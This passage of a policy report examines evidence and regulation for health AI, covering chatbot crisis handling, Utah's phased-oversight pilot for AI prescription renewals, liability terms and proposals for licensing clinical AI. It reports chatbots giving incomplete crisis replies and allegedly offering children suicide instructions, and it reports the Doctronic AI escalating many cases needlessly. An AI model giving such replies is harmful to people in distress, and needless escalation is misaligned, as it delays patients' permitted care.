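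A chatbot can recognize a crisis and still give an incomplete response. *Large language models for late-life depression* compared three chatbots on questions about depression in older people. Each chatbot gave 30 responses to crisis cases, and 12 of ChatGPT's were complete, compared with 8 of Gemini's and 4 from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Completeness is a demanding standard, and the chatbots seriously underestimated urgency much less often, in 2% to 8% of responses depending on the chatbot.

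OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week send ChatGPT messages that explicitly indicate suicidal planning or intent, and that 560,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Medical Economics. Even a 1% failure rate in the first group would mean that ChatGPT responded badly to more than 10,000 people a week. These counts can't establish whether ChatGPT makes people worse, because many of them would have been suicidal anyway and some may have found the conversation helpful.

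### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Crisis detection screens for a rare condition, so most of its alarms will be false. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. For each million users, it would flag 1,425 of the 1,500 people at risk and 9,985 others, so about one alarm in eight would be correct.

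The response to an alarm should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Showing a banner with a helpline number to 10,000 people who don't need it does little harm, so a developer can set the threshold for showing it very low. The missing banners in the Mount Sinai test are therefore hard to excuse. Having trained staff contact everyone the detector flagged would mean more than 11,000 calls per million users every week. A more practical design would have the chatbot ask direct questions after the first alarm and bring in a person if the answers confirmed the danger.

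Therabot's trial is the most relevant evidence on handing conversations over to people, but every participant who used the chatbot was monitored, so the trial cannot show how much harm the monitoring prevented. A banner is a weaker kind of handover because the person in distress has to call for help themselves.

Age limits protect only some of those at risk. OpenAI offers its Health feature to adults only. For ChatGPT in general, the company says it predicts users' ages, gives a more protective version to those whose age it is unsure of, and provides monitoring tools for parents (Sky News, *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI*, 2026). Age prediction can err in both directions, and a 16-year-old misclassified as an adult loses the protection. Adults need safeguards too. Seven lawsuits in November 2025 blamed ChatGPT for suicides and delusions, and six of the seven people concerned were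 adults (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI has put its most visible safety effort into testing by clinicians. More than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 sample responses. This is a good way to find bad replies, and it has probably helped improve newer models. But it would not have found the main problem in the Oxford study, where many users received a correct suggestion and did not use it. Bean and colleagues therefore want developers to test health chatbots with a varied group of real users before release.

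Where a company puts its safeguards also matters. During early testing of ChatGPT Health, people with access held more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. A safeguard that worked only in ChatGPT Health would have missed most of their health conversations.

### Laws and lawsuits

Illinois has one of the strictest laws. Passed in August 2025, it bars anyone from offering AI therapy to the public and allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. The ban stops companies from selling a chatbot as a therapist, but it probably does much less about a general chatbot that people use as one, because its maker can say that it doesn't offer therapy. The law could also keep people in Illinois from using a carefully monitored system like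 Therabot, while still letting them confide in an untested chatbot.

Federal regulation has a similar gap, because whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A statement that a chatbot is not for diagnosis or treatment therefore helps to keep it outside the FDA's rules. In November 2025 the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed what evidence and monitoring the FDA should require for mental health devices that use generative AI. As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorized any such device. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do.

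State attorneys general have turned to consumer protection law, which covers how a company describes its product. In December 2025, 42 of them asked AI companies for stronger safeguards and more rigorous testing (ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and offered instructions to children considering suicide, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The state also claims that users have lost critical thinking skills and that minors have become addicted to the chatbot. Later that month, several states subpoenaed the company over user safety. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it took their concerns "seriously", would respond "constructively" and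 already had measures to protect its customers.

Florida's case depends more on whether OpenAI's assurances of safety matched what it knew than on whether chatbots are good for people's health on average, which the court doesn't have to decide. A disclaimer may be a weak defence if the company also promoted the product for the use it disclaimed.

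## Utah's trial of AI prescribing

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic. Unlike chatbots that only give advice, it can send an order to a pharmacy. In October the state let a second company's AI write initial prescriptions for acne. In both pilots, physicians approve every prescription at first, and the plan is for them to check only a sample later. Utah has to decide how much evidence it needs before it stops requiring a physician to approve each prescription.

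### A temporary exemption from the law

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox, in which the office can suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time while it monitors the results. To do so, it needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

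The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The division agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice or discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. Federal law still applies, and injured patients can still sue. Doctronic must send monthly reports, including complaints and any harm it learns of, and the office can end the agreement at any time.

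In its application, Doctronic relied mainly on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits that its two founders helped write. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study is weak support for using the AI to renew prescriptions, because urgent care deals mostly with new complaints, while a renewal depends on how a long-standing condition has changed.

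### How a renewal works

The agreement describes these steps:

1. The patient creates an account, and an outside company verifies their identity. Doctronic tells them that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. Doctronic looks for newer prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that holds records of the medicines people have been prescribed. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
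4. The AI asks what the drug is for, how well it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal seems appropriate, it orders a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex, contradictory or worrying, it escalates to a physician.
6. The pharmacist sees that the order came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.

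After a limited number of renewals, which varies by drug, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose.

The original list had 192 drugs, including contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It left out controlled substances, and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that it also excluded painkillers, injectables and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. "Painkillers" presumably means opioids, since ibuprofen and naproxen were on the list. The list also included a cough medicine and a headache remedy that contains butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming, though neither is an obvious choice for a programme meant to renew routine medicines for chronic conditions.

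Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and told Medical Economics (2026) that the fee covers the cost of verifying identity and retrieving records. This seems to conflict with the agreement, in which the company promised to pay for identity checks itself. If the AI doesn't clear a request, the patient can have a free video visit with a physician.

### Three phases of physician review

The agreement withdraws physicians in stages:

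| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

On the A0 to A4 scale, the AI works at A2 (human-confirmed execution) in phase one. It moves to A3 (bounded delegated action) in phase two, because the order then reaches the pharmacy before a physician has seen it. This is the important step for safety, even though physicians still check every case in phase two.

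Other accounts describe the phases differently. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two. Medical Economics reports that physicians review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, not 250 patients overall. With nine classes on the drug list, that rule would require 2,250 reviews before the AI could act alone on all of them. This would be a much better test, because with 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs, physicians might see most drugs only once or twice.

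The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with it, but doesn't specify the results needed to start the next phase. Phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. None of these measures tracks whether patients stay healthy, though the company must report any harm it becomes aware of.

The state has not hurried so far. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July, although the company expected to move to full automation soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

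### The figures to May and September

In May the state released results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. These percentages have different denominators, so it helps to convert them into counts for every 1,000 requests:

| | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed (91%) | 655 |
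| First physician wanted more information (9%) | 65 |
| Neither physician accepted the renewal (3%) | 22 |
| **AI escalated** | **280** |
| Physician agreed with the escalation (69%) | 193 |
| Physician thought it overcautious (31%) | 87 |

The 69% and 31% refer to clinical escalations, and in the table all 280 escalations are assumed to be clinical. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and usually found the renewal acceptable. With these second reviews included, at least one physician accepted 97% of renewals.

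Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews that produced the May figures. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures for January to September, and the radio station KUER published them on October 22, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Doctronic reports no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state.

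The AI completed at most 26% of requests, which seems to conflict with the 72% in May. The May figure may count only requests that reached a decision, leaving out patients who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that isn't on the list. If so, both figures could be right, but the lower one is a better guide to how much work the service saves doctors.

If physicians reviewed about 600 renewals, the 13 flagged cases are just over 2% of them, close to the 3% that neither physician accepted in May. Dividing 13 by all 2,317 requests would give a misleadingly low 0.6%, because most of those requests never led to an AI renewal.

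### Why 97% agreement is not a safety rate

The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Suppose the two physicians are equally strict and each would question 9% of renewals if they saw them all. Since both question 3%, each questions another 6% that the other accepts, which leaves 85% that both accept. The same judgments can therefore produce an agreement rate of 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether a renewal must be accepted by both physicians, by one designated physician, or by either.

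A more useful measure of safety is the AI's sensitivity, the share of requests needing a doctor that it escalated. By the first physician's standard, 258 of every 1,000 requests needed a doctor: the 193 that the AI rightly escalated and the 65 that it would have renewed without more information. The AI caught 75% of them, or 90% if only the 22 renewals that neither physician accepted count as misses. This sensitivity looks much less reassuring than 97%, but it is an estimate from rounded percentages, and a physician wanting one more blood test doesn't mean that the renewal would have caused harm.

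Agreement also depends on what the physicians could see, because they judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, the AI and the physician would probably both approve the same dangerous renewal, and the case would count as agreement. Physicians who see the AI's recommendation first may also defer to it, as earlier trials of automation bias found.

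The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. That is a fairer benchmark than 100% agreement, since doctors often disagree about treatment. But both benchmarks have the same weakness, because two physicians looking at the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong.

An agreement rate also doesn't distinguish trivial errors from dangerous ones. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the disagreements in the first monthly reports posed at most a "minor-to-moderate risk", and the state had received no reports of serious incidents. These results are encouraging, but they came from a period when a physician could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so they can't show what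 would happen without that check.

The same page reports that outside testers found security weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, and that the state judged the safeguards adequate for typical users.

### The pressure to escalate less

Physicians thought 31% of the escalations were overcautious, and these waste their time and delay the patient's medicine. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But the state's office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

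The state is right to be patient. With a lower threshold for approval, the system would approve some of the 87 requests in every 1,000 that it now escalates unnecessarily, but probably also some of the 193 that it escalates with good reason. The agreement rate measured before the change would no longer apply to the system patients were using. Adding drugs would create the same problem, and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, hopes eventually to include some injectable diabetes medicines.

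Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor who sits on the state's advisory group, calls this "scope creep". In her JAMA Health Forum commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she warns that companies may be able to change a product substantially after approval with less scrutiny than it first received. A simple protection would be to send any new drug, and any major change to the model, back to phase one.

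### The medical board's demand for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only once it was live, more than two months after the parties signed the agreement. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending that the pilot be suspended immediately. They argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

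Alan Smith, the board's chair, gave the Associated Press the example of blood thinners, which are on the list and can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He said that when he sees people after six months, their situation has often changed.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that the state could cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. The department also reminded the board of its advisory role.

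Physician review is a good reason not to stop phase one, but the board's main objection is about what happens when that review ends. The board also had a fair complaint about process. Perrone reports that the five-member group overseeing the programme consisted of AI specialists and included no doctors.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also supported suspension in May. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state has since set up a working group with the board and asked for its help judging about 40 new pilot proposals.

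### Missing laboratory results

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of May 6 addresses the critics' main technical point. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has been getting, but it doesn't reliably show blood tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses or the notes from a hospital stay, all of which may be in the patient's electronic health record.

A hypothetical patient takes metformin for diabetes. Her kidneys clear the drug, and a recent hospital test shows that they are failing. She feels well and hasn't heard the result. When the AI asks whether her blood tests are up to date, she truthfully says yes. Nothing she says contradicts the Surescripts record, so nothing triggers an escalation.

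Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues made this criticism in JAMA Internal Medicine in August. They found nothing in the public documents to show that Doctronic has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, in a passage that Nonalgorithmic quotes.

The objection is strong, but requiring recent test results would partly answer it. A rule can't catch a bad kidney test that the system never receives, but it can block a metformin renewal and send the patient to a doctor when there is no recent test. More patients would then have to see a doctor, including many who came to Doctronic because they don't have one.

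For that reason, the state rejected the strictest of its three options, which would have allowed renewals only for patients whose records Doctronic could retrieve or who accepted a free video visit. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office preferred a compromise in which Doctronic recommends sharing records or having the visit, and asks patients why if they decline both. The third option was to change nothing.

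The office argued in part that ordinary renewals are often careless too. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, telehealth doctors renew drugs for people they have never met, and pharmacists in most states can provide an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. In Utah that refill can be for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. The AI should be compared with this kind of care rather than with the thorough reassessment that the medical board described.

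The comparison has limits, which the memorandum partly admits. A doctor in an emergency department can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Past results also matter most in managing chronic disease, which is Doctronic's purpose. An emergency refill covers a patient until they can reach their prescriber, whereas Doctronic can take the prescriber's place for several renewals in a row. The office concedes that there is limited precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals, so it is unclear what standard Doctronic should have to meet.

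Two of the office's other reasons are weaker. It argued that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Warfarin is absent, but the list includes levothyroxine for thyroid disease and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, both of which need blood tests, and the memorandum calls for tests with several listed drugs. The office also relied on physician review in phase one, but that safeguard disappears when missing records become most dangerous. In the May data, physicians wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended, and in phase three no physician would be there to request it in time.

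The office weighed these risks against the harm from people not taking their medicines, which it links to about 125,000 US deaths a year. That figure covers every reason people don't take them, including cost and side effects, and Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in obtaining a prescription. Easier renewals could plausibly help some of these patients, but about three months after launch, the state reported on its status page that it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

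### Stricter rules for riskier drugs

The memorandum also proposed changes for particular drugs:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list, along with similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each renewal, and escalate if any answer is yes. Require current laboratory results and regular physician visits |
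| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never renew a short course automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

These rules are better than a general instruction to escalate complex cases because each one addresses a known way the drug can cause harm. They also fill some gaps in the patient's record. If a patient on a blood thinner answers yes to the question about black stools, the rules send them to a physician even if no record mentions an ulcer. The questions still depend on patients noticing and reporting symptoms.

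Ticagrelor also reduces clotting and is on the original list, but the memorandum doesn't include it among the drugs that need the extra questions. Utah's slides for the medical board confirm that the state removed one drug and clarified the process for certain others. The removed drug is probably flecainide.

### Who answers for a mistake

A patient whose doctor renews the wrong drug knows whom to complain about. If Doctronic's AI makes the same mistake, responsibility could fall on the company, a physician who reviewed earlier cases, the pharmacy or the state. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello said courts have not yet decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

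Doctronic tried to limit its liability through its terms of service. According to the May memorandum, the terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services created no doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient with one drug would almost always be limited to $200, even after a serious bleed.

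The office wanted the malpractice waiver deleted, and wanted AI renewals exempted from the damages cap and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship. It reasoned that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgment. That seems right, and it would be strange to suspend the rules that protect patients from unlicensed prescribers while also letting the company opt out of malpractice law. The state's slides list updated terms among the improvements to the pilot.

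It is unclear how much changed. Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in August that the terms still denied a physician–patient relationship, capped damages and required patients to arbitrate individually. They also noted that the agreement frees Doctronic from the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and make it available. A patient who suspects an error may therefore struggle to find out what the AI asked and why it approved the drug, although the agreement requires the company to log the AI's decisions for review.

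Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for its AI, but this is useful only if patients can make a claim. The maker of the eye-screening software IDx-DR went further by accepting liability for its diagnoses, and Utah could make the same commitment a condition of phase two.

### First prescriptions for acne

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorized its AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. The one-year pilot covers treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Prices start at $4.99 a month.

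*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and checks a weekly sample from then on.

A first prescription demands more of the software than a renewal, where a clinician has already made the diagnosis and the patient has already taken the drug. Nolla's AI has to decide whether the patient has acne, yet it needs only 100 approved cases before acting alone, compared with 250 for Doctronic's.

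The shorter trial is still defensible, because the likely harm is much smaller. Patients can see if a cream isn't working or is irritating their skin, and they can stop using it, but someone whose blood thinner has become dangerous may notice nothing until they bleed. In this respect Nolla's pilot is closer to the insulin pump, where errors show up quickly. Renewing apixaban may be the riskier task, even though it looks more routine.

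A hundred patients are too few to test whether the AI works equally well for everyone. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, for example, but if only ten of the patients had dark skin, even several wrong diagnoses among them could be due to chance. The state could require a minimum number of patients in each group before it reduces review.

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state's programme also includes pilots from Legion and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined. Researchers from both health systems sit on the state's advisory group. Outside clinicians could check the companies' data for the state, provided they see the cases themselves and not just summaries.

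### What would justify the next phase

Before Doctronic enters phase two, the state should know how often the AI approves a renewal that could seriously harm someone. Measuring this requires reviewers who don't work for the company and see the patient's full medical record. They should examine a random sample of approvals, including those the first physician accepted, without knowing what the AI or that physician decided. The 10 volunteers could do this if they have the records.

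The sample has to be large enough to rule out an unacceptable rate of serious errors. If reviewers found none in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 600 renewals the upper limit would be 0.5%, and with about 3,000 it would be 0.1%. The pilot had fewer than 600 by September. A limit of 0.5% might be acceptable for allergy tablets but not for blood thinners, so it would make sense to let each class of drug advance separately.

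Reviewers should also judge a batch of ordinary renewals made by clinicians, mixed in with the AI's so they can't tell which is which. This would test the state's argument that conventional renewals are no better informed. If doctors make serious errors in 2% of cases and the AI in 1%, holding the AI back would harm patients. If the rates were reversed, that would be a good reason to stay in phase one, however high the agreement rate.

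Phase two needs a deadline for each review. The agreement requires only that physicians review renewals afterwards, and in its letter the state says "soon after". Checking within a day, rather than at the end of the month, gives a physician time to call the patient before the patient has taken many wrong doses. The state should also follow patients for at least the length of their supply and count hospital visits, bleeding and abnormal blood tests, because the company may never hear about these if it waits for complaints.

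Moving to phase three needs even stronger evidence, because random checks often miss rare errors. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them are seriously wrong. A random 10% sample would miss all five in about 59% of months, and a 5% sample in about 77%. Physicians could find more errors, and might spend no more time, by reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs and fewer renewals of the safest ones.

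## Proposed rules for granting autonomy

Utah sets its terms for AI prescribing one company at a time. The state's slides for its medical board list what is still missing, including a framework for judging an AI's competence and a standard way to report near misses. Academics, doctors' groups and a think tank have proposed general rules to fill these gaps. They disagree most about whether the law should treat autonomous AI as a device, like an insulin pump, or as a practitioner, like a nurse or doctor.

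### What the law covers now

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical products and the states regulate who may practise medicine, so software that prescribes by itself involves both. In an article on Utah's pilot, Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, noted that prescribing had previously required years of education, supervised training, examinations and a licence.

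The FDA does not treat all medical software as a device. Under a 2016 law, decision software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can check the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

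IDx-DR cannot qualify because it analyses photographs. A tool like Nairobi's AI Consult, which gives clinicians a reason with each warning, might qualify, but software that renews a prescription with no professional involved does not.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of these conditions. It had expected exempt software to offer more than one option. It now generally won't enforce the device rules against software that recommends only one, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change does not apply to software that acts alone. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) interpret the new guidance as placing autonomous agents under FDA regulation, and report that the agency has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. Utah can suspend its own licensing rules for Doctronic but not federal device law,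 so the company may still need the FDA's permission.

Manufacturers normally need a new FDA decision before they make a significant change to an authorized device. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer describes each planned change, how it will test the result and what could go wrong. If the update passes those tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. The maker of eye-screening software might use such a plan to add a new camera, on condition that sensitivity stays above 85%. These plans suit a general language model less well, because a new version can behave differently in ways that nobody anticipated.

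The federal government is also funding an attempt to take an AI agent through the device route. In January 2026, ARPA-H, its agency for ambitious health research, announced the ADVOCATE programme, which aims to develop an agent that helps manage cardiovascular disease around the clock and to obtain FDA authorization for it. The programme also covers a separate AI system to supervise such agents in use. This system could catch some errors cheaply, but if it has only the same record as the agent, it will also miss a kidney test that is absent from that record.

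The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Under Article 14, the manufacturer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it. These duties do not require a person to approve each case. Software such as ChestLink could presumably continue to report normal X-rays without a doctor, as long as staff could monitor it and switch it off.

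The act originally set August 2, 2027 as the start of these duties for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start to August 2, 2028 at the latest.

### The case for licensing AI as a practitioner

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) argue that device rules suit narrow, well-defined tasks, while language models can do many different things. Responsibility is also harder to trace. As Penn LDI explains in its summary of the proposal, one company may build a model, another may adapt it and others may add plug-ins. Medicine already manages providers with broad and uneven skills by examining them, supervising them, limiting their scope and continuing to check them.

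Under this plan, an AI would pass technical tests and then complete a supervised "residency" at an accredited health system. A digital licensing board could put the AI on probation, require a software patch or revoke its licence, and would keep a public database of disciplined models. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for higher-risk functions and restricted licences, and the developer for lower-risk functions that the AI performs more independently. This would give developers a reason not to seek independence for their AI too early.

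Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a related plan in JAMA in April 2026, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether a doctor's involvement will keep making AI care better, but both want a licence for AI that works without one. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how it would work in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors:

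1. The AI scores at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialty exams.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, with clinicians reviewing its cases, until it has performed adequately on a set number of patients.
3. It receives a licence for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.
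4. The licence lapses after one or two years unless the AI earns a renewal, and monitoring continues throughout.

Congress would have to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight to run the scheme, and the office's certification would bind the states. Bergman argues that helping existing clinicians work faster cannot make up a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians, so some AI has to take over a defined part of their work.

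The examination is the weakest part of the plan, because a model can do well on exam questions and still fail to help the people using it, as in the Oxford study. The supervised period is a much better test, but the clinic in Bergman's example has hardly any doctors left to supervise. It would need reviewers from elsewhere, and they would see only what is in the record.

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make licences much easier to get. The August version includes useful protections that would give patients a right to know when AI is treating them and prohibit companies from steering them towards a treatment for financial gain. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the September version, which would give a state 90 days to decide on an application. If the state missed the deadline,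 the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. This is a bad rule because the busiest and least expert agencies would license the most systems without examining them. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed.

| | Evidence required | Who decides | Who is liable | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Safety and performance for a stated use | The FDA | Courts decide under ordinary liability law | Recall or withdrawal |
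| Bressman and colleagues | Technical tests and a supervised pilot | A digital licensing board, with roles for the FDA and state boards | Clinician and institution, or the developer where autonomy is greater | Suspension or revocation |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Medical exams and a supervised period in the clinic | A new federal office | The institution using the AI carries much of the responsibility | The licence lapses unless renewed |
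| Cicero Institute bill | For a full licence, performance matching a prudent human provider | A state agency, within 90 days | The licensed company, with some damages capped during the trial period | Fines or loss of the licence |

### The case for keeping AI a device

A software fault can affect everyone who uses the product at once, as the insulin pump recalls showed, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients. Device regulators already have tools for this kind of failure that medical boards lack, such as recalls and compulsory injury reports.

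Licensing also works partly because a licence matters to the person who holds it. Nonalgorithmic argues that a board can examine and discipline doctors and ask them to explain a decision. Under the Cicero bill, the licence would bind a company while software made the decisions, and the physician named as medical director would not automatically be liable for them. Calling the software a provider could therefore leave patients with fewer people to hold responsible.

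Device rules can also permit a great deal of autonomy. The FDA's controls for insulin algorithms let a pump set its own doses without treating it as a nurse. But a pump has only one task, and an FDA reviewer could not write equally specific controls for everything that might come up in a primary care visit.

The most useful parts of the licensing plans are the limited scope, the supervised period and the expiry date. Lawmakers could attach all three to a device without treating the software as a practitioner. The American Medical Association (AMA) took a similar position in its October 2026 framework. Nonalgorithmic quotes the framework's definition of licensure as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity", which the AMA distinguishes from a licence to practise medicine.

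The AMA followed this with a brief on liability, which assigns responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for design, health systems for where and how they use the AI, and physicians for decisions where they can meaningfully exercise judgment. This is fairer than blaming the last person to sign off, but courts would have to decide how much judgment a hurried physician could meaningfully exercise.

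The AMA's positions aren't fully consistent. In a press release, the AMA clearly distinguished AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports a policy that AI tools must be part of a physician-led team and work at a physician's direction. An AI that takes over a clinical function can satisfy that policy only if a physician is allowed to give the direction in advance, as a general instruction covering many patients.

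### What the medical boards want

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents and advises the boards that license and discipline US doctors, but cannot bind them. Its 2024 policy, written mainly for doctors who use AI, stresses human accountability, informed consent and privacy (FSMB (2024)). According to the legal news site JD Supra, the federation cautioned boards against regulating particular applications because the technology changes quickly. But it also advised them to review their definition of medical practice so that they could oversee anyone who provides care, "human or otherwise".

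That left open what a board should do about an AI that acts without a doctor. In May 2026 the federation set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, particularly for AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a physician (FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026)). Its remit includes state sandboxes such as Utah's. In July, 11 organizations asked the federation to go further and have boards oppose AI prescription renewals until their legality and safety had been reviewed (Public Citizen (2026)).

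Landi (2026) reports in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* that the federation has since called for physician-level standards and tighter accountability for AI that diagnoses or renews prescriptions. The recommendations have no force until state boards adopt them, and a state can overrule its board, as Utah already has.

### A scope of practice and a safety case

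All these plans specify who gives permission. A hospital or regulator also needs to record exactly what it has permitted and why. In their November 2026 paper, Liu and Liu propose two documents for this.

The automation scope of practice records what the software may do and under what conditions. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes an earlier version, in which a hospital splits its work into small tasks, rates each by risk and by how easily someone can check the result, and decides who may act and who must supervise. Some tasks, such as high-stakes diagnoses that are hard to verify, stay with physicians.

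The autonomy safety case gives the reasons for allowing those actions. Engineers use safety cases in other dangerous industries. *Artificial intelligence in health care* defines one as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Writing the argument down exposes unstated assumptions. Liu and Liu's version must also list the remaining risks.

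Suppose a clinic wants software to adjust amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug, for patients who measure their own pressure at home. This would be A3, bounded delegated action. The scope of practice might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
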